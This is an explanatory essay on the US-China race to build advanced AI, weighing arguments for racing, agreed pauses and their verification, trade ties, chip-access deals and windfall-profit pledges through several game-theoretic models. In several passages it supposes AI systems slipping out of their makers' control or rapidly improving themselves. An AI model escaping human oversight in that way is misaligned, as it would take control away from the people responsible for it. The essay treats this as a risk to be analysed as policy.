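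Some of those most opposed to slowing down AI development would also allow more chip sales to China. Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that Beijing has so far avoided buying. Sacks wanted Nvidia to be free to sell all but its latest generation. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, finds this hard to reconcile with Sacks's warnings about losing to China. If every month counts, a chip that speeds China up by several months should matter more than a safety test that delays America by one.

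Safety rules may also reduce the American lead less than Sacks fears. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, giving it a lead of one to two years. The post concludes that safety rules are too minor to affect the race much, and that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt. But it defends ordinary safety regulation, which is much milder than the slowdown Amodei wants.

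### Would the leader slow down, and would the rival wait?

Critics doubt that a leader would use its lead to be more cautious. In *Racing to the Precipice* the leader always does, because winning by a wider margin gains it nothing. A real government may want the widest margin it can get, for military power or profit, and may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. Sacks treated a lead of six to nine months as a reason to hurry. Amodei could therefore help build a lead that Trump refuses to use for caution.

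One reply is that a lead at least gives a government the option of caution. Amodei's proposed laws are meant to ensure that the government takes that option. They would require safety tests and outside evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Such laws are a better answer than trusting the leading government's good sense, but a government that refuses to slow down is unlikely to welcome them.

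A growing lead may also provoke the rival. Bauschard argues that China could see a lead that Americans consider a safety margin as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American AI effort. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, since each side would want to disable the other's data centres before falling permanently behind. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes this dangerous world more likely. China's state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

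Supporters of a large lead reply that China wouldn't negotiate with a weaker United States. In May 2026, when American and Chinese officials were discussing AI guardrails in Beijing, Bessent said that China was interested because America was ahead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). A lead and export controls don't rule out cooperation. In September, after the Global Times editorial, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, even though American controls on the most advanced chips remained in force.

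Bessent had an obvious interest in crediting the lead, however, and neither guardrails against criminals nor a hotline required China to give up any ground in the race. China was also only about seven months behind. Aschenbrenner expects China to bargain once it knows it can't win, which is plausible if defeat leaves it with something worth keeping. *Safety Not Guaranteed* partly supports him, since even a hostile laggard in its model stops gambling once it has no hope of winning. But that laggard can gamble only by deploying risky technology of its own. China could also attack the leader's data centres or the Taiwanese factories that make its chips, and it would have most reason to do so just before its position became hopeless.

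## The case for agreed restraint: racing harms the racer too

Advocates of restraint can accept almost everything Aschenbrenner believes about superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner an overwhelming military advantage, racing to build it would endanger the state that races, even if that state builds it first. They take no view on whether it would give that advantage, but anyone who thinks it wouldn't has less reason to race.

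### The premises that make racing attractive

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would have to arrive suddenly and defeat nuclear deterrence. If it grew slowly, rivals could keep up by building their own systems, or step in to stop the leader. They could also deter an attack if their nuclear missiles still worked.

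A nuclear-armed government that expects to lose its deterrent permanently has a motive to attack before its rival finishes building advanced AI. It wouldn't want an all-out war, so it might try a smaller attack, such as a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, and hope that its rival didn't escalate. Katzke and Futerman think it might even consider using tactical nuclear weapons. They cite the simulation games of Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which countries that were behind regularly ended up fighting.

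They look for ways to race without this danger and find none. A rival that didn't understand superintelligence wouldn't attack, but it wouldn't be racing either. Secrecy would be very hard to keep, because a project this size would show in electricity use, construction and supply chains. A rival that expected to win also wouldn't attack, but this would happen only in a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security against spies would stop the rival from keeping up by stealing the leader's work, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

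The same assumptions make losing control of the system both worse and more likely. The system could defeat any army, including that of the state that built it. A sudden advantage implies very fast progress, perhaps because AI is improving itself. Methods that controlled one system may then fail on a much more capable one built soon afterwards.

Even a superintelligence that obeyed orders could destroy the political system it was meant to defend. The few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. Aschenbrenner hopes the constitution would restrain them, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would produce the system quickly and in secret, without the public debate needed to decide who should control it.

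None of this shows that a state should hold back alone. In one of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would be as bad for the United States as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead. So an agreement has to convince Washington that the chance of China going ahead is below 10%.

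### A wider set of dangers

Rendall and colleagues rely on weaker assumptions. They describe a "triple risk" of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. War could come well before superintelligence. A state falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly automated retaliation. Both sides might also enter a war expecting to win, for example because one didn't know that hackers had already compromised its systems.

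In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned that a race would leave less time and money for alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They also doubted that the winner's advantage would last, since spies might soon copy the winning system.

A government might accept these dangers anyway if it feared defeat enough, a condition known in the race models as high enmity. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think that officials might similarly tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

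### Sabotage and preventive attack

A country might hold back from a breakthrough if it expected a rival to attack in response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a deterrence proposal on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Each power would threaten to sabotage or destroy its rival's data centres if the rival tried to build superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The proposal is appealing because it requires no treaty and little trust.

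Critics doubt that the threat is credible. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney express similar doubt in their post *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The political scientist James Fearon questions the underlying fear because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

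These criticisms also weaken Katzke and Futerman's case, because a race is less likely to end in war if governments wouldn't attack. But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. The threat is therefore least believable early on, when deterrence would be least risky, and by the time it is believable, the two sides may be close to war.

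### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues work out when two states would choose to pause without any threat of attack. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses to make its AI safe runs no such risk. The states' choices depend on four quantities: the gap in capability between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. The harm is measured against the value of winning safely, so a harm of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

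The four quantities produce four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, both states race because each fears its rival's victory more than losing control. In Trust, each will pause if the other does. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

The next table applies their formulas, with uncertainty set at 0.1. Racing adds 0.15 to capability, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead is still more likely to win even if it pauses and its rival races.

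| Leader's lead | Winner's advantage | Both race if the cost is below | In between | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 | Trust | 8.9 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Trust | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | Subversion | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Subversion | 2.2 |

When the rivals are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is possible once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It is assured only when that ratio reaches 8.9. A clear lead lowers the ratio needed for an assured pause to 3.6, which partly supports those who want a large American lead. But if the ratio is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader's caution only gives its rival a chance to catch up.

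A smaller winner's advantage lowers every threshold, so sharing the gains from AI would make a pause easier to reach. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible has the same effect. If that uncertainty doubles, the thresholds for evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2.

Governments act on the harm they perceive. A government that takes human extinction seriously might put that harm far above 8.9, while one that expects a bad accident might put it below 1. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm is rising. They point to opinion polls, warnings from scientists, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes founded since. These show that concern has spread, but signing a declaration requires very little of a government, and President Trump has since refused to slow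 down.

### Risk, trust and hidden progress

The states in that model choose only once. In two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, rivals can watch and respond to each other. The rivals are firms, though the economists suggest their results might also apply to the United States and China.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms, each developing a technology. The risk of a shared disaster grows for as long as either continues, and a firm that stops can't start again. Suppose the danger eventually becomes large enough that each would stop if the other did. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, both stop by a definite point, because whoever stops first knows the other will follow. If they learn of it too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes.

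Trust matters too, because a firm may suspect that its rival is reckless and will never stop. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can make things worse when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop, so neither goes first. Stopping early becomes the better choice again only when detection is fast enough.

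In the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or keep to a safe pace. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium.

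This qualifies the earlier finding that safer technology can lead to a faster race. Lower risk encourages racing in this model, but faster safety research encourages restraint, because firms lose less by waiting for safety to catch up. Even very fast safety research doesn't guarantee restraint, because the firms may still race if both expect a race.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. When a firm can keep new capabilities secret for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so breaking an agreed pause becomes more attractive. A rule that made AI companies disclose their internal models sooner would therefore make a pause easier to sustain, as long as rivals believed the disclosures.

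### How long an agreement could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge. Its speed is *a* + *δG*, where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month.

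At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If the leader halts, diffusion falls toward zero as the gap closes, and the follower has to close the last part mostly through its own research. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, although it was only six months behind. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*.

Gan calculates the 81% rather than measuring it, by taking the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and working out how much diffusion would make them consistent. All the figures in the model are illustrative.

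A leader that pauses alone has to resume within a year or lose its lead, whereas two countries that pause together can wait longer while both work on safety. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if they race, 27% if they first pause together for 12 months, and 7% if they pause for 24. But these figures assume that the first country to finish the most dangerous stage of development also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79%.

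Gan doesn't assume that the countries are in a trust game, and the numerical example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. An agreement therefore needs monitoring. If a cheat is caught in time, the race resumes and the cheat gets 1.0. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 on average, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

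The agreement gets harder to enforce over time because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that starts cheating after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, while one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The less time there is to detect cheating, the more monitoring the countries need, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. The next table shows when that happens in a planned 36-month pause.

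| Conditions | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

A follower that is six months behind the leader but has as much compute could catch up in 4.4 months. That is too little time for a pause to begin unless monitoring becomes cheaper, so selling chips to the follower could make a pause harder to keep. This gives supporters of restraint a reason to favour some export controls, even if they reject the goal of winning the race.

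The dates depend heavily on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence. The example sets one of them, the perceived danger of a race, at a 40% chance of catastrophe. If the countries believed the 80% from the racing scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race to punish a country that cheated. Its threat to do so would not be credible until safety research had made racing less deadly, and the pause could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Greater danger helps restraint in most of these models, but it can also make a threat to resume racing hard to believe.

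### Could anyone catch a cheat in time?

The main objection to an agreement is that a secret project could succeed before anyone noticed. Katzke and Futerman reply that verification doesn't have to be perfect, since under the payoffs in their trust game, restraint is worthwhile even with only a one-in-nine chance that the rival will hold back too.

That low figure depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. Their example gives this outcome a payoff of 0, barely worse than the 1 that each state gets if both race. If the payoff were −20, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner fears, a state would have to be 72% sure that its rival would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race is nearly as bad as defeat, because it risks war and loss of control. Much of the dispute over verification is therefore about how much worse losing a race would be than racing at all.

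Katzke and Futerman also expect cheating to be easy to spot, since a superintelligence project would need enormous new data centres. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks. They admit that an agreement covering all AI would probably fail, because inspectors with enough access to tell civilian from military AI might also learn military secrets. They think superintelligence is different because a project to build it would be separate from ordinary business.

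This is doubtful, because the companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI services, and they can use the same chips to serve customers and to train stronger models. Inspectors would have to know both where the chips were and what they were doing. Governments and companies might resist that access, even though Katzke and Futerman expect states to accept some loss of secrecy for an agreement this valuable.

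Gan's result also suggests that inspectors could miss most cheats and still deter cheating. But with a 32% chance of detection, 68% of attempts would succeed, and a government that thinks defeat would be permanent may not accept those odds. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would fund in the basic example. Deterrence may be enough between governments that judge their interests correctly, but it gives much less protection against one that gambles.

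Better algorithms could eventually let developers evade even good inspectors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will one day be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Katzke and Futerman concede that controlling development would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. An agreement that relies on finding huge data centres can therefore only delay superintelligence, and its value depends on whether researchers learn to control superintelligence during the delay.

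## The case for market integration: shared gains weaken the motive to race

Supporters of market integration want to weaken both governments' reasons for racing. An agreement to hold back leaves those reasons in place and relies on inspectors to stop the governments from acting on them.

### An old argument about commerce and peace

Montesquieu wrote in Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that the "natural effect of commerce is to incline to peace". He argued that two nations that trade come to depend on each other, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. He claimed only a tendency, and he also thought that commerce corrupts pure morals while softening barbarous ones.

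The English journalist Norman Angell gave the argument its best-known modern form in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that conquest no longer made the conqueror richer, though he is often remembered for claiming that war had become impossible. The wealth of an industrial country lay in credit, contracts and skilled work, which an army would destroy by trying to seize them. If German troops emptied the vaults of the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German banks and merchants too. Angell expected governments to keep preparing for war as long as they believed conquest was profitable, and he wrote the book to change their minds.

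Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that war between economically interdependent countries would leave even the victor poorer. He is often remembered for wrongly predicting that such a war could not happen. The First World War fits his argument better than that reputation suggests, since Britain and France won and came out of it deep in debt. But it also showed that governments may fight a war that makes them poorer.

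Angell's reasoning applies only partly to AI. It fits a contest for customers much better than a race to superintelligence. He thought a conqueror gained little because it needed the cooperation of the people it conquered. If advanced AI could do most human work, a dominant state might not need a rival's workers or bankers, and could gain from dominating it.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described a world in which many ties among companies, officials and private groups connect countries, and military force matters less. They presented this as an ideal type, and it fits the United States and Canada better than two military rivals. They also argued that interdependence gives the less dependent partner power over the other, so it does not guarantee harmony.

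### AI as a stag hunt

*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) makes a newer case for cooperation. Babic and Wong, who teach philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, argue that the parties in a race compete for something that only one can have and that neither can easily keep from the other. Their example is the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses.

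AI differs from this on both counts. One person's use of a model doesn't stop anyone else from using it, and anybody can run the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. But a model's owner can shut people out, as OpenAI has done with users in China. Babic and Wong conclude that AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. They see the reward for cooperating as partly commercial gain and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins because one side overestimates the other.

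This conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Economists usually use the term "club good" for something that many people can use but its owner can withhold, such as a streaming service. Two states competing over a club good could be in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on what each would gain by racing alone. Many countries can use the same model at once, but only one can lead in military power. The owner's ability to shut others out is also a reason to race, because the country that comes second needs the winner's permission to share in the gains.

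Babic and Wong are more convincing when they say that cooperation could make both countries better off. They want international institutions with ways to settle disputes, and they expect countries such as India, France and Saudi Arabia to have some bargaining power. But they still need a way to guarantee the loser its share.

The Chinese government also presents AI as something to share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) notes that "shared benefits" is one of three fundamental principles in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which offers poorer countries help with AI infrastructure and access to AI products. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. According to *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Xi Jinping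 and Donald Trump met in Washington in September 2026 and said their countries should "leverage respective strengths rather than guard against each other".

China has an obvious interest in openness because the United States is withholding chips it could use. Its offers to poorer countries may also win it customers and diplomatic support, which Dennis and colleagues describe as a motive for both powers. China's self-interest doesn't make the case for cooperation wrong. But its help for poorer countries gives the United States no stake in China's success, so it does little to reduce the American motive to race.

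### What the loser would still gain

If the likely winner of the race promised to sell its AI to everyone or share the profits, the second-mover payoff would rise. In the RAND model, this can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. According to Dennis and colleagues, a country that trusted the promise might do better to invest less in AI and take its share than to run a risky race.

Much depends on what the winner shares. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between resources for building AI (such as computing power and algorithms), access to finished systems, and money. They warn that sharing particular AI technologies could narrow the gap and draw a laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Money is safer, although a government can spend it on chips. Some help has little to do with racing. For example, the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects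 in orbit to help prevent satellite collisions.

The promise is the weakest part of this plan, because the winner could stop selling AI services. A country that had cut its own AI programme would then be worse off than if it had never accepted the offer. Access to AI services also does little for a government that fears military defeat. China might welcome American medical AI and still refuse to accept being unable to deter American forces. Sharing gains through market integration reduces the commercial motive for racing, so its effect depends on how much of the motive is commercial.

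### What a rupture would cost

Trade could also restrain rivals because both would lose it in a conflict. Xu (2026), in *Managing Sino-American interdependence*, calls this "mutually assured economic pain", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Xu is a senior fellow at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute. He argues that if the United States or China tried to cripple the other by cutting its supply chains, it would also hurt its own companies, consumers and financial markets. He thinks this restraint is stronger than in earlier rivalries because the two countries share production systems and research networks as well as trading finished goods.

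Xu doesn't claim that trade guarantees peace. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its energy trade with Europe, and he thinks this trade failed to prevent the war because it was concentrated in one sector, lopsided, and easy for either side to use as a weapon. He wants economic ties that are broader and more balanced.

Even balanced trade may not slow an AI race, because racing doesn't end trade. A government can cut safety testing and build larger data centres while its exporters carry on as before. Trade would deter it only if its trading partner were willing to punish reckless AI development by cutting trade, despite the harm to its own economy, and had made that clear beforehand. Xu doesn't propose such a threat. His argument applies better to war than to racing. An attack on a rival's data centres, or on the Taiwanese factories that make its chips, would certainly disrupt trade, so economic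 ties could make a race less likely to end in war even if they don't slow it.

Trade also creates groups that would lose from a rupture and can press their government to avoid one. Babic and Wong point to American households that benefit from cheaper electronics. There are many such households, but each gains only a little, so few are likely to lobby about AI policy. Companies have more at stake. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee on sales, and critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accused him of "selling out" national security.

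The H200 case shows a difficulty with relying on business to slow the race. The companies with the most to gain from trade may be selling what a rival needs to catch up, and a chipmaker can profit from a race by supplying both sides. AI developers can profit from it too. In Beijing Review, Paraná observes that OpenAI has described AI as a race the United States "can and must win" and has used competition with China to argue for infrastructure and favourable policies. So business lobbying may help keep trade open without slowing the race.

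### What trade can reveal

Governments can end up in conflict because they misjudge how far a rival is willing to go. The political scientists Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer argued in 2001 that economic ties give governments a way to show resolve that is more convincing than words and less dangerous than moving troops. A government that imposes a sanction harmful to its own companies shows that it cares about the dispute without using force. Washington might, for instance, suspend some profitable trade to show how seriously it took evidence of a secret superintelligence project.

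However, Beijing might conclude that Washington was simply trying to win. Paraná describes a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions encourage China to become self-reliant, and China's progress then convinces Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. Sanctions also send the wrong signal in a trust game, where each side needs to know that the other will hold back. Continued dependence might be a better signal, because a country that keeps relying on its rival's chips gives the rival some control over its AI programme, which it would be unlikely to do if it planned to break away. China's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that it does plan to break away, though Beijing may only want to protect its own chipmakers.

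Shared suppliers and customers also make it easier for states to see how far a rival has progressed. In the race models, this knowledge can calm a race or intensify it. At best, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, a state might learn that it is far behind and let its opponent win.

Trade also gives a government an incomplete view of its rival's AI, because the government can't test models that the rival's companies keep for their own researchers. Those models may be the most important, because AI can speed up AI research without being sold. A government that saw only the products might underestimate its rival, or fear that the rival has made large advances in secret.

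### Market access in return for safety

A large market can raise safety standards abroad without a treaty. If a government lets companies sell AI only when they meet its safety rules, a foreign company that wants customers there has to comply. It may then find it cheaper to build one safe version for everyone than to maintain two. The other benefits of trade work by changing what a country gains or loses from the race, but these rules can make the AI itself safer, even if the rivals still distrust each other.

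The European Union's AI Act is the clearest existing example. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer AI in the EU, and it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. But the Act doesn't cover systems marketed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports similar exclusions in other jurisdictions and notes that rules for military AI are often unpublished.

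Because of the word "exclusively", a general-purpose model that a company sells to both hospitals and armies is still subject to the rules for its civilian sales. A state could avoid the rules by building a separate military model, and a company could keep its strongest model out of Europe. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would probably accept losing European customers.

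*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a larger version of this arrangement. An International AI Organization would certify countries that regulate civilian AI to an agreed minimum standard. National regulators would deal with the companies, so leading states would worry less about foreign inspectors learning their companies' secrets. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

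Sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost of enforcing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by agreeing to do so together. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack think that a few major players could start the organisation and let their trade policies draw in the rest.

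The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging precedent. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and bars its members from importing them from non-members. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Trade measures weren't the only reason. A fund helped poorer countries with their costs, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell, whereas governments that want superintelligence have no substitute for it.

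The protocol also shows a limit of import bans. Its members considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with an ozone-destroying solvent, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. An import ban on everything whose supply chain includes uncertified AI would be even less feasible, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. A ban on AI services themselves, or on chips, would be easier to enforce.

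The organisation's success would also depend on which countries joined. If it included most of the world's rich markets, it could put real pressure on a country that stayed out. But if the United States and China led separate organisations, the rules might only reinforce the division between them. Because the proposal leaves out military and intelligence AI, even a successful organisation would make only the commercial part of the race safer while governments raced in secret.

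Several proposals would make access to chips a reward for cooperation. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would not export large quantities of the best chips to a country until it complied with the safeguards of an international AI agency. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. It would create a presumption against any sale of AI chips to non-members and require chips to be tracked from the factory until they are installed in declared data centres.

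*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that chip manufacturers add tamper-resistant parts that inspectors could audit, and that governments let the manufacturers sell to more countries in return. Manufacturers would gain customers, and governments could check how buyers used the chips, even in hostile countries.

Unlike Amodei's chip ban, these plans offer China a way to earn access. They would also give China more compute, which in Gan's model shortens the time China needs to catch up and makes a pause harder to maintain. The benefit would therefore have to come from the inspections, and the tamper-resistant parts would have to withstand a government that owned thousands of the chips and had years to take them apart. The offer also loses value as China learns to make good chips of its own.

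### Giving part of the prize away

Another approach is to promise others a share of the gains before anyone has won the race. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would commit to donating much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Their main aim was fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* to examine whether it would also make a race safer.

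In their version, the winner donates a share *τ* of its prize. Firms value the donated part less than money they keep, by a fraction *w*, so a *w* of 0.4 means that a donation is worth 60% as much to them. Winner and loser get the same benefit from the donated part, and compete only for the rest. For the purposes of the race, the clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τw*).

A larger pledge lowers the enmity and makes the leader safer. The next table applies the formulas to the earlier example, in which the leader is 0.2 ahead and the enmity is 0.8, with *w* set to 0.4.

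| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 83% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does best by pledging to give away 83% of its prize. Without a pledge, it would keep the whole prize, but only if it survived a 75% chance of disaster. An 83% pledge is the smallest that removes the danger, so the leader gains nothing from a larger one. The laggard also does far better with the pledge than without one.

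Bova and colleagues find that firms often have good reason to sign the clause before they know who is ahead. In their standard example, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, both gain from pledging the whole prize if they value what they donate at least about 60% as much as what they keep. When the race is more dangerous, the clause also attracts firms that value donations less. With enough competitors, a firm would sign even if it would rather see a competitor win than see its own winnings go to the chosen causes. The clause takes effect only if everyone signs, so no firm has to give up its advantage alone.

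They also test whether a firm would want to leave after learning its position. A leader might wish for a smaller pledge but would rarely prefer no clause at all, because without one the laggard would again have a reason to cut corners.

That incentive lasts only until the race is over. In the table, a leader that pledged 83% and won safely ends up with 0.67, but it would have 1 if it broke its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If companies are racing, a government may still be able to make the winner pay, but no court could force a state with superintelligence to do so.

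The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize and give part of it away, which is possible with AI profits but not with a military advantage. And safety in this model improves sharply when the prize shrinks, which may be too optimistic. In Gan's model, halving the winner's prize still left a high chance of catastrophe.

Shared ownership could make a promise to share the gains from AI easier to believe. Dennis and colleagues list shares in AI companies among the ways to spread those gains. Suppose American and Chinese funds each owned a fifth of the other country's AI industry. If one industry made all the profits, the winning country would get 80% and the loser 20%, so the gap would be 60% of the profits instead of 100%. The shares would also pay dividends during the race, so each side could see before it ended whether the other was honouring the arrangement.

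A government could still seize or freeze its rival's shares in a crisis, as Western governments froze Russia's foreign reserves in 2022. If each side held shares in the other's companies, either could retaliate, but the loser's retaliation would do little harm if the winner's companies held all the value and its own were worthless. Shareholders also normally receive information and vote on company decisions. Neither government would want its rival to have those rights in a leading AI laboratory, so the funds would probably have to accept only a share of the profits.

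### Technology in return for staying out

A leader could also offer its rival technology in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with help for civilian nuclear power.

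Sharing technology can persuade a rival to stop racing where offering money would fail. A rival that stopped in return for a yearly sum would fall further behind each year, until it could no longer threaten to start again, and then the leader could stop paying. Shared discoveries help the rival keep up, so it can still resume the race if the leader breaks its word. This gives the leader a reason to go on sharing. No outside authority has to enforce the bargain, and neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

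When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is moderate. This is probably because a laggard that is very far behind can't make a real threat, so the leader has little reason to share, while one that is almost level may prefer to try to win, and the leader would be afraid to help it.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once the United States is sure to win, because by then China could no longer threaten to race. An earlier offer would be more believable but also riskier for the United States, which would be sharing its discoveries with a country that could still come first. Nobody knows whether the present gap of about seven months is in the range where a bargain could work, because the model uses abstract quantities that nobody has measured for AI.

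The two governments would also have to separate the technology that China gives up from the technology it receives, which is hard with AI. New drugs or better batteries designed by American AI would probably be safe to share. A more efficient way to train models would improve medical software, but it would also help to build superintelligence. Even if China only had access to a finished American model, it could train its own model on the outputs, a technique called distillation, and gain much of what the bargain was supposed to withhold.

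## The case against relying on trade: dependence becomes leverage and commerce feeds rivals

Sceptics of market integration accept that trade makes both sides richer, but object that it also gives one side leverage over the other and that a rival can spend its gains on weapons or on the AI race. If they are right, trade could give both governments new reasons to fear coming second.

### Dependence as a weakness

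In *Structural Realism After the Cold War*, Waltz (2000) argued that economic interdependence is a weak force in international politics and can promote war as well as peace. As a realist, Waltz thought states must look after their own security because no higher authority will do it for them. States that can will therefore avoid relying on goods that others could withhold in a crisis. He also suspected that interdependence was more an effect of peace than a cause, because trade flows freely where peace already looks secure. Even very close economic ties may not hold people together. The Soviet Union broke up even though its factories depended heavily on one another.

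He disliked the word "interdependence" because it suggests that partners need each other equally, which hides the power of the less dependent one.

Farrell and Newman (2019) extended this argument from pairs of countries to whole networks, and called the result weaponised interdependence. Commercial networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where most others already are. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out of it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

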